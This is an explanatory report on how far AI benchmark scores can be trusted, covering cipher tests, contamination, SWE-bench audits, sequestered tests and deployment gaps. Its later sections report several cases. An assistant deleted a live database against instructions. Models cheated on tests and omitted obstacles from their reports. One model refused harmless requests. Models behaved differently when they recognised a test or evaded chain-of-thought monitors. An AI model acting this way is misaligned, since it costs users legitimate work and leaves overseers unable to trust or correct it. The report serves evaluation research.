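There were only 25 texts of each type, so the difference between 80% and 68% is three messages and may be due to chance, but the larger differences are not. GPT-4 had scored below 3% on shifts 6 and 9 when it had to answer directly. GPT-4o decoded much better, partly because it wrote out its steps unprompted. It didn't write them out when encoding, which is the same procedure in the other direction, and its encoding accuracy on the two rarer shifts was at most 4%.

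In another version of the test, the model first had to write out a table matching each letter with its substitute. GPT-4o's tables were correct, but only 2% of its final texts were right for English words at shift 9, counting encoding and decoding together. An auditor who used the table to judge whether the model "knew" the cipher would have been misled about how well it could apply it.

Musawi and Lu attribute the advantage of shift 3 to its frequency in web text. The fresh messages in their test prevent a model from reproducing memorized answers, but they do not remove the benefit of extra training on a particular shift. The benchmark uses only four shifts (3, 6, 9 and 12), so a developer could train a model on just those.

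*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found an even larger gap between two related ciphers. Claude 3.5 exactly recovered 98% of messages in a Caesar cipher but only 1% of those in the Vigenère cipher, which cycles through a list of shifts. GPT-4o recovered 66% and 1%. Vigenère has many more possible keys and is harder to solve, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of frequency than the one between rot-13 and rot-2. It does show that certifying a model as "good at ciphers" would leave unclear which ciphers it can solve.

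In *STRATEGY-INDUCT*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) returned to testing all 25 shifts, using Prabhakar and colleagues' word list. They were studying how to generate better prompts, and in the process tested 18 models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. When simply asked to think step by step, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of the words, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at its highest reasoning effort, decoded 98.4%. The study appeared in May 2026, but its models date from early 2025 or before, so it does not cover the current leading models.

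GPT-4's pattern of failures no longer applied to o3-mini, which could not have averaged 98.4% if it had failed on 22 shifts. But it could still have done badly on one shift. It was tested on 25 words per shift, or 625 in all, and got ten wrong. If all ten had been in the same shift, its accuracy there would have been 60%. Even on a shift where it got all 25 words right, its true error rate could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

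All the words also came from the most likely of the five groups. On these easy items, o1 had shown no difference between a common and a rare shift, so a high score on them does not show whether the difference would return with nonsense strings.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of prompts shows that a change that improves a model's average can reduce its accuracy on a variant that worked before. Their own method raised GPT-4o's average from 79.5% to 84.8%, with the larger gains on the less common shifts, but lowered its accuracy on rot-10, where the model often confused the positions of *s* and *t*. Another prompt, which asked the model to choose a strategy first, cut o3-mini's score from 98.4% to 24.6%, which Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to answers in the wrong format. Whether those answers count as failures depends on whether a person or a program will read them in deployment.

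Between GPT-3.5 and o1, the list of shifts a model could not handle changed almost completely, but rare variants and unlikely answers remained harder. Traces of this pattern appear in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, for which Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small open models random strings and asked which shift had produced each one. No answer was better than any other, yet every model favored certain shifts. One strongly preferred a single shift, which the researchers think may reflect Caesar's use of 3. The experiment did not test decoding, so it cannot show that the models would decode that shift better.

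### Historical ciphers in 2026

Models' ability to break ciphers without a key also changed quickly. In *RASHID* (March 2026), Bafna, Shim and colleagues disguised ten languages, including French and Hindi, by replacing each letter with another, and presented them to models as new languages. Their main model was GPT-5.1. The study worked only if the models could not decipher the text, so the researchers checked this and found that the models could not undo the cipher even with step-by-step instructions.

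By June 2026, *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* (Antal, Pavuk and colleagues) had reported that ChatGPT could solve selected typical examples of encrypted historical postcards, most of which use simple substitution.

In the autumn, people using general-purpose models solved dozens of historical ciphers, as the news agency AFP reported in The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, and needed to learn very little about codebreaking to do it. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers and checked Church's solution, said in October that AI had solved most of the list since mid-September. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant material to work from.

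The tasks are too different to measure progress between March and October. Bafna and colleagues ran a check as part of a translation study, while Church's model worked on a single letter for hours. But the check supported a claim that a model could not do something, and anyone who repeats the study with a newer model would have to test that claim again.

Unsolved ciphers are especially useful as test items because the solution to a message nobody has ever read cannot be in the training data. Tomokiyo's list is also better evidence than scattered success stories, because it existed before the models that solved ciphers on it. But it does not provide a success rate, because many people tried, perhaps many times each, and most failed attempts went unreported. An auditor could cite the solutions to refute a claim that AI models cannot break such ciphers, but not to certify how likely a model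 is to solve the next one.

A solution may also be hard to verify. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved a 370-year-old cipher in 44 minutes. A reader replied with a link to a file labeled as a refutation. In an account published by Vals AI, the tester wrote that no other leading model had produced a verified solution in months of attempts. The tester also described telling Fable to avoid ciphers that could support many plausible answers. This was sensible, because a model that favors likely text can produce a fluent reading that the cipher does not support.

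A model that can read Napoleon's military code can very probably also decode rot-2. But the same kind of inference failed for GPT-4, which could decode rot-1 and rot-3 but not rot-2. An auditor can check this for a few dollars, and should test unlikely messages as well as ordinary ones.

### What changes when the model can run code

In their study of o1, McCoy and colleagues suggested that letting a model run Python programs might be one remedy. A program for shift ciphers needs only one line of arithmetic. Because it takes the shift *k* as an input, it handles rot-2 as easily as rot-13, and "owl" as easily as "own".

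Code tools change what the test measures. A model without them has to carry out the procedure on the letters itself, while one with them has to decide to write a program, write it correctly, give it the right shift and the complete message, and report the output unchanged. A model with tools can still fail at any of these steps. It might answer from memory when the message is short instead of running the program, or "correct" an odd word when copying the result.

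However, the program provides much stronger evidence about untested shifts, because an auditor can read it and confirm that it works for every shift *k*. No number of rot-13 messages could establish that for GPT-4. If the system always runs the same program and returns its output directly, the auditor needs to test only how the system extracts the shift and the message from a request. If the model writes a new program each time, the auditor also has to sample those programs to estimate how often they are wrong.

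When the user does not name the shift, a program can print all 25 possible decodings, and the model has to choose one. The choice is easy for an ordinary sentence but may be impossible for a password, where a preference for familiar shifts or likely words could affect the answer.

Tools can raise a model's score so much that the score is misleading for a product whose access to tools differs from that of the tested system. The auditor should state in the certificate which system they tested. Code helps only with tasks whose procedure somebody can write down. For tasks such as the legal memos, the auditor still depends on how the model handles unfamiliar cases.

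## New, altered and secret versions of standard benchmarks

An auditor can list every shift cipher that a test left out, but most benchmarks have no such list of variants, so researchers who distrust a high score usually make a new version of the test. Some write new questions using the original method or change details in the old ones, and others keep the questions secret. The usual worry is contamination, meaning that the model's training data contained the test questions or close copies.

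### Rebuilt tests for photographs and school mathematics

In the 2010s, the main test of image recognition was ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an eight-layer neural network easily beat other programs on it in 2012 and set off a "deep learning revolution". Developers then tuned their models against the same test images for years. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a second test set, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. If the earlier gains had come from fitting the old images, the most heavily tuned models should have lost their lead. Recht's team concluded instead that the new photographs were slightly harder.

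Researchers had the same worry about language models' scores on GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. Scale AI, which supplies AI data and tests, wrote 1,000 new questions to match its difficulty and structure. The company published only 50 of them to keep the rest out of training data. Some models scored several points lower on this new test, GSM1k, than on GSM8K, which suggests that they had memorized part of the original. The leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both.

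In GSM-Symbolic, also from 2024, researchers at Apple turned GSM8K questions into templates and varied the names and numbers. Scores generally fell when only the numbers changed. They fell much further when the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

Those models are now old, but the two designs still test different things. A model that had memorized GSM8K would do badly on GSM1k, but one that had learned a narrow rule might do well, because the questions have the same structure, and then fail when a tester changed something the rule relied on. A good score on GSM1k therefore supports a claim about more questions of the same kind, while a good score on GSM-Symbolic also supports a claim about new variants, but only of the kinds the researchers thought to create.

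### Why rankings are more reliable than scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, draws a broader lesson from the ImageNet years in the essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He writes that models usually rank in the same order on different data sets, but their accuracies change even when the data sets are similar. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that the main scientific product of benchmarks is rankings rather than measurements of individual models.

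A ranking is enough for a researcher deciding which design to develop further. An auditor's certificate usually states an accuracy, which does not carry over to a rebuilt test as the ranking does. Suppose two models score 90% and 85% on an old image test, and 78% and 72% on a rebuilt one. The better model is still ahead, but an auditor who had certified it as 90% accurate on such images would have been wrong by 12 points.

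Hardt no longer trusts even the rankings of language models. A weaker model may rank higher because its training data happened to include more material like the test, and nobody outside the developer knows what that data contained. Hardt's remedy is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them. This makes the comparison fairer but is little help to an auditor, who has to certify the model people will use, not the fine-tuned version.

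Many current benchmarks also combine results from many tasks into one ranking. Hardt notes that adding weak models to such a ranking can change the order of the strongest ones.

Marking is becoming harder too, because models now outperform the people who would check their answers. Developers hope to use other models as judges, but these judges are biased toward their own output. Statistical methods can correct the bias with a small number of human-marked answers. However, if the new model is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction can at most halve the number of human-marked answers the evaluator needs.

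### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, is the best-documented recent case. Each task comes from a resolved issue (a bug report or request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that resolves the issue. The grader then runs tests that the model has not seen. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the change broke nothing.

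Some of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. It published this set in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, and developers widely used it when announcing new models. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and explained its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

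The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

- In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests insisted on details that the description did not require. One test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a correct solution under any other name failed.
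- In 18.8%, the tests checked for additional behavior. One task described a single bug, but the tests covered three that programmers had fixed together.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

This amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the other tasks but none of these would have scored 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the practical limit.

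OpenAI first suspected contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description did not ask for. The model's chain of thought mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Tasks like this can expose contamination, because a model can pass them only by guessing the missing information or by having seen it before.

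The company then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task for 15 turns, trying different ways to draw out memorized details. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. Each of the three models being questioned reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

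There is strong evidence that these models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. Flawed tests lowered the scores and memorized solutions raised them, so the best model's 80.9% could have been higher or lower than the share of such issues it could really fix. The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Checking such tasks is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but it would miss most tests that accept incorrect work.

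### SWE-bench Pro and its first scores

OpenAI recommended that developers report results on SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI had released this benchmark with longer and more varied tasks, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety, a research organization.)

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 500 | 731 |
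| Programming languages | Python | Python, Go, TypeScript, JavaScript |
| Change in leading scores | 74.9% to 80.9% in six months | 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months |
| Result of OpenAI's audit | Serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 often-failed tasks | About 30% of all tasks broken |

Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it appeared, while comparable models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, an essay arguing that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) treat the gap as evidence that the earlier scores partly reflected training data, though they concede that harder tasks explain some of it. They also link the low scores to code that was not publicly available. But according to OpenAI, the 23.3% was a score on the public tasks, so non-public code cannot explain it.

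When a model scores lower on a new version of a benchmark, the two scores alone don't show whether the old test was contaminated or the new one is harder. Suppose a model scores 75% on the old test and 25% on the new one. The old score may have been sound, and the new tasks may be much harder. Or the tasks may be equally hard, and the model may have memorized the solutions to two-thirds of the old ones and solved a quarter of the rest.

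To separate the two explanations, a tester has to control for one of them. GSM1k does this by matching the difficulty of the old questions. The coding benchmark LiveCodeBench instead records when each problem was published, so testers can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training data ended.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a third approach, from a 2024 study of two older coding benchmarks. Models did better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. If the familiar problems were also easier, difficulty could help explain these gaps, as it could the gap between Verified and Pro.

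### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI's recommendation lasted five months. In July 2026 the company audited the 731 public tasks and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these by running the tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. Five experienced engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken.

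The faults were similar to those in SWE-bench Verified, but some tasks also had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers identified this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

The model with the top score, 80.3%, passed about 587 tasks. The engineers found faults in all but 482 tasks, so at least 105 of the passes were on faulty tasks. Lenient tests could account for about 69 of these, which leaves at least 36 passes on tasks where the tests were too strict or the instructions were incomplete or misleading. The model may have worked out the missing requirements from the surrounding code, or it may have remembered them.

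Memorization is a realistic possibility. OpenAI's February check found only a few, milder cases of contamination in SWE-bench Pro. But by April, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI reported its own score with the note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization", and Anthropic published a similar warning with Claude Opus 4.7.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and now hopes experienced developers will write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. Benchmarks written by experts can also contain errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a major update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that experts had written and vetted.

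Ganhotra proposes that every published score come with an audit trail: the results of manual review, any requirements hidden in the tests, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. The second score matters because a model that scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified could have scored anywhere from 77% to 97% on the 418 tasks outside the flawed 82, depending on how many flawed tasks it passed. Outsiders cannot calculate the true figure because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task.

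### Private tests and saturation

A natural response to contamination is to hide the questions. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tested whether hidden questions keep a benchmark useful for longer. They studied 60 text benchmarks and measured saturation, which they define as the loss of reliable differences among the best models. If *s*₁ is the score of the best model, *s*₅ that of the fifth best and *n* the number of questions, their index is

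*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

and SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*].

SE is an estimate of how far apart the two scores might be by chance. The researchers divided by √*n* instead of the usual *n* so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. The index is close to 1 when chance could explain the gap between the models and close to 0 when the gap is clear.

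The index was 0.7 or higher for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and a benchmark's age and size predicted saturation better than whether its questions were secret. Akhtar and colleagues therefore advise benchmark creators not to rely on private questions alone.

Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which weakens this finding. Even if private benchmarks became saturated half as often as public ones, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least two of the four would be saturated, which would make the two groups look alike.

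The effect of size is partly built into the formula. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 80%, the index is 0.67 for a benchmark with 100 questions and 0.02 for one with 10,000. The effect of age was modest and, in a simple comparison, not statistically significant.

Even so, secrecy may do little to prevent saturation, which can happen without a leak. As models improve, a benchmark stops distinguishing between them once they have all mastered it. Developers who know the subject and format of a private test can also train on similar material, and they learn something about the test from every score they receive, as the theory of reusing a test set shows.

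Saturation is also a different problem from contamination. Akhtar and colleagues note that it can reflect real mastery. A benchmark on which five models all score 99% is useless for choosing among them, but if its questions are sound and new to the models, an auditor can still use it to certify each model's accuracy on questions of that kind. Whether the models have seen the questions matters a great deal for this purpose, so the study gives auditors no reason to stop keeping test items secret.

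### NIST's sequestered tests

In a sequestered test, the items stay on the evaluator's system and developers never see them. NIST launched a program of such tests, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. The program's overview lists two ways to take part (NIST, 2026).

A data provider volunteers an original data set that nobody else can access and a meaningful task to perform on it, and a model provider volunteers a model. NIST runs the models on the data, scores them all by the same measures and publishes the results with their uncertainty. The data provider learns how well leading models do its task, and the model provider learns how its model compares with others.

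The program is still small, and began with three tests and results from one model. All three tests involve analyzing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, using models that handle both pictures and text, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. The evaluation period opened in August. NIST intends to expand to hundreds of tasks and to accept sensitive but unclassified government data.

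This arrangement removes the most obvious route to contamination, since a developer cannot train on data it has never had. NIST also has no model of its own to promote. But as with any reused test, the data will gradually become less useful if NIST does not replace them. Outsiders also cannot check the items for mistakes, so faults like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro might last longer in a sequestered test.

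The evaluator also has to keep the answers from the model during the test. CSIS reports that in July 2026, models under test obtained information that helped them cheat.

The most useful feature of AITE for an auditor may be that the data come from outside NIST. If a hospital submitted a random sample of its scans, the score would estimate how well a model reads scans at that hospital. The estimate might not apply to a hospital with different equipment and patients. In the early phases, NIST will choose data sets partly for how easily they fit into the program, so the collection as a whole will not be a random sample of the work people give to models.

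### Open problems as test items

Open problems in mathematics, like unsolved ciphers, are the clearest example of unseen test items because they have no known answer for a model to memorize. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI models, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of these problems within a few months of 2026. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with the company's internal Claude models.

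These proofs refute the claim that models can only repeat what they have seen. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes such results as an "existence proof" that AI can make major contributions to research. As with the ciphers, though, most announcements leave out the failures, so an auditor cannot calculate a success rate. When OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in August, Willison (2026) noted that the company gave the cost of each solution but not how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them.

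OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it released 722 papers with results on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The success rate was therefore about 9%. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

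Even this rate depends on what counts as a success, and it is about 6% if only full solutions count. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. One of the most important results, a major step toward the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from the standard procedure, so it should not count toward that procedure's success rate. Leech and colleagues also mention a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. To predict the success rate on new problems, an auditor would need to know how OpenAI chose each set of problems.

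*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, reports how often five AI models solved open mathematics problems under fixed conditions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 difficult and significant problems that Paul Erdős had posed and nobody had solved by August 2026. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A solution counted only if the model wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

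Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied setups. Counting the first run, it solved two problems on all ten attempts and three others on four of ten. It made 172 attempts at the remaining 63 problems and solved none. Success depended much more on the problem than on luck, so an average over all attempts would poorly predict the result on any particular problem.

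Requiring proofs in Lean makes the test harder in a way that may not matter to a mathematician. For one Erdős problem outside the benchmark, an OpenAI model's proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code. A model might find a proof but spend its whole budget before finishing the Lean version.

An unsolved problem may also be more familiar to a model than it seems. According to Epoch AI, even the most impressive AI results as of July 2026 had applied known techniques. The answers were new, but the methods could have been in the training data, much as a new rot-13 message uses a familiar cipher. Once someone publishes a solution, models can train on it, so the problem is no longer a clean test. Epoch AI therefore plans to exclude any problem whose solution appeared before a model's training data ended.

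### Where the test items come from

Open problems are as secure against memorization as test items can be, but they are far from what most users ask of a model. A model's record on Erdős problems is weak evidence of whether it can find a precedent missing from a legal memo. Keeping test items secret also guards against memorization, but whether the items represent actual use depends on how the evaluator chose them.

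The SWE-bench tasks came from real projects but were still an imperfect sample of programming work. OpenAI explains that the original issues were written for people who could discuss them at length. A benchmark task leaves out that discussion, whereas a programmer who uses a coding assistant can usually answer its questions. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reads that a model scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified and reorganizes a team to use it for sorting and handling bug reports. Replacing the tasks with secret ones from the same projects would make the score more trustworthy but would not show how the model handles that team's bugs.

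Developers' internal benchmarks are the most secret, and outsiders can learn the least from them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a private coding test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for the previous model. As Ganhotra notes, the company did not disclose what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. The higher score suggests the newer model is better at something, but a buyer cannot tell whether that is the work they need done.

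Evaluators can keep the items secret and still publish where they came from. For example, they could report that the items were a random sample of one company's requests from March, how many were of each kind, who marked the answers and what share of the items a second reviewer had checked. Developers would have little to memorize, and an auditor would know which population the score describes.

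## How tested models behave once deployed

The last step in certifying a deployed model is to infer what the system people use can do from the tested model's score. This inference can be wrong even if the test items are fresh and the score is correct. The most basic reason is that the decision to deploy may depend on something the test did not measure.

### When the decision depends on something else

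Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, offer a way to check whether benchmark results are sufficient for making a decision. They group candidates with identical benchmark results. The benchmark is sufficient if the right decision is the same for every candidate within each group. Otherwise, at least two candidates with the same results require different decisions, and no rule based only on those results can be right about both. In symbols, if *E*(*s*) is the benchmark result for candidate *s* and *D*(*s*) is the right decision, the benchmark is sufficient exactly when *D*(*s*) = φ(*E*(*s*)) for some rule φ.

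For example, two models with the same rot-13 score may call for opposite decisions from a buyer who needs rot-2.

The researchers demonstrated the problem in a simulation. Eight numbers described each candidate, and each measurement was a weighted sum of them. The benchmark's four measurements captured only three independent combinations of these numbers, and the value that mattered in deployment depended partly on combinations the benchmark didn't capture. The researchers used conformal prediction, which calibrates prediction intervals on known results so that they contain about 95% of new results from the same source. Intervals calibrated on benchmark results contained 94.98% of new benchmark results but only 10.07% of deployment values. Intervals calibrated on deployment values contained 94.42% of deployment values.

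Mansouri and Arai chose how much of the deployment value the benchmark would miss, and coverage fell as they increased that amount. The 10.07% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often deployed AI systems behave as predicted. The result does show that a 95% guarantee applies only to the quantity used to calibrate it.

A perfect benchmark score would not close the gap. Let δ be the largest error on the benchmark quantity, *g* the size of the part of the deployment measurement that the benchmark cannot detect, and *R* how far a candidate can vary in that undetected direction. Then

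deployment error ≤ δ + *R*·*g*.

With δ = 0, the benchmark settled the decision for all candidates at *g* = 0, 69.9% at *g* = 0.5, and 45.4% at *g* = 1.

The study's main real data come from chemistry and materials science, not from language models. In Tox21, a collection of laboratory tests on chemical compounds, the researchers treated seven tests as the benchmark and an eighth as the deployment question, and found that 97.9% of cases were ambiguous. Yet a rule that gave every compound the most common answer in its group was wrong only 1.19% of the time. A single exception makes a whole group ambiguous, so a benchmark can leave nearly every case uncertain and still support a low average error. Here, though, the benchmark contributed little to the low error, since the best rule based on the seven tests made 85% as many errors as giving every compound the same answer.

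In JARVIS, a database of materials, the benchmark task was to predict each material's formation energy, and the deployment question was whether its band gap, which affects how it conducts electricity, exceeded a threshold. Decisions based on formation energy were wrong for 20.3% of materials. The researchers cut this to 0.128% by deciding immediately only when all similar materials had the same answer and measuring the band gap otherwise. But they could decide only 2.46% of cases immediately, so almost all of the improvement came from measuring the band gap. The approach was worthwhile for JARVIS if a measurement cost less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision, and for Tox21 if it cost less than about a hundredth as much.

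Better evidence can also make a benchmark sufficient for most cases without the need to measure each one. A classifier trained on results from the eighth Tox21 test could decide only 1.55% of new compounds using the other seven tests alone. When the researchers added descriptions of each compound's structure, it decided 92% and got 0.95% of all the compounds wrong.

The example closest to an AI audit involved eight simple classifiers of handwritten digits. In a median of 22.7% of cases, their results on clean images did not determine whether they would still be correct if the image was noisy, blurred, partly covered or slightly shifted.

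### The version that developers can ship

A test can measure the right quantity but on a different version of the model from the one deployed. Apple's devices include a language model of about three billion parameters that app developers can use in their own products. Apple's technical report gives results for a version with an adapter, an add-on that specializes the model for one task, such as summarization. Developers cannot use that adapter, so *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audits the general version that they can ship and compares it with three open models of similar size.

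| | Apple's model | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Ministral-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently answered a question with a false premise | 69.1% | 26.4% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Refused a harmless summarization request | 18.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrote a summary that the source text supported | 86.2% | 81.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |

Apple's model usually invented an answer to questions with a false premise, such as those asking about a property of something that does not exist. It should have declined to answer or corrected the premise. Its summaries were the most accurate of the four models', but it refused nearly one in five harmless requests, and Apple's more permissive setting made almost no difference.

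Outsiders cannot test the version with the adapter, so the audit does not show whether it would have done better. Pandey and colleagues object that Apple's public figures describe a system the public cannot use or check. They do not dispute the results or accuse the company of misconduct. The audit has a similar weakness, because the researchers did not record which software version they tested. If Apple updates the model, a later auditor won't know exactly which version the results describe.

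The scaffold, or harness, around a model can matter as much as the model's version. This is the software that sends requests to the model, connects it to tools and keeps track of its work. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests, and 62.7% with the default one. Either score could therefore appear on a certificate that named only the model.

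Instructions can also change how a model reports its work. In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, instructions added to the company's coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions. A company that builds its own product on either model without such instructions may not get the same improvement.

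A scaffold's effect on one model may not carry over to another. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues tested three leading models with four scaffolds in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026). A scaffold that prompted the model to help users check its answers raised one model to the top score for giving such help, but had no measurable effect on another.

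Changing where a model runs sometimes makes little difference to its test results. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how well language models operate particle-physics software, reports that one model passed 14 of 28 tasks on a local machine and 16 through an online service. That difference is within the variation between repeated local runs. Twenty-eight tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but the result gives no reason to assume that every change of server invalidates a test.

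### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Users also care whether a system will do the same thing tomorrow, or when they reword a request. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University studied this for agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. They adapted twelve measures from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Their initial results covered 14 leading models and more than 500 benchmark runs, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The later conference version covers 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

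The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web searches and files, and 26 of the original 50 tasks in τ-bench's simulation of airline customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. The twelve measures fall into four groups.

| Property | How the researchers tested it | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran every task five times | Low in all models, with little improvement |
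| Robustness | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail | Most models coped with failing tools and new formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Newer models' average confidence was closer to their success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling successes from failures |
| Safety | Had a language model check the records for broken rules | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

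For a task on which an agent succeeds with probability *p*, the researchers measure outcome consistency as (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Of the two hypothetical models that both scored 80% on 200 questions, Model A, which always failed the same 40, would score 1. Model B, which had an 80% chance on every question, would score 0.36 over many runs and would complete the same task five times in a row only 33% of the time.

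The finding on predictability also combines two abilities, calibration and telling successes from failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its success rate. But it reports the same confidence whether it succeeds or fails, so a user cannot tell from that number which results to check.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, measured here as an average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. A company that replaces a model with a more accurate one therefore cannot assume the new one will be more consistent.

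These experiments still took place in a laboratory, on two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and the researchers chose which disturbances to introduce. The newest models they tested predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4. Rabanser and colleagues mention failures in actual use, such as when Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Such incidents confirm that serious failures happen but do not show how often.

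### Models that recognize a test

The guarantees from random sampling hold only if a model treats a test item as it would treat the same item from a user. A model that can recognize a test may treat the two differently. Training rewards output that scores well, so the model may learn to behave well only when it detects signs of grading.

Suppose an agent never breaks a rule when it recognizes a test, but breaks it 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 80% of the test cases, it will break the rule in 2% of all test cases. If it never mistakes real work for a test, it will break the rule 10% of the time in deployment. Running more of the same tests would only make the 2% estimate more precise.

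Models sometimes state that they suspect they are being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic said that it still considered the model safe, but that its tests needed to be more realistic.

OpenAI found more evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra recognized when it was being evaluated than it had found for GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card (the developer's safety report) quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. This makes recognition harder to measure, since evaluators often look for signs of it in that text.

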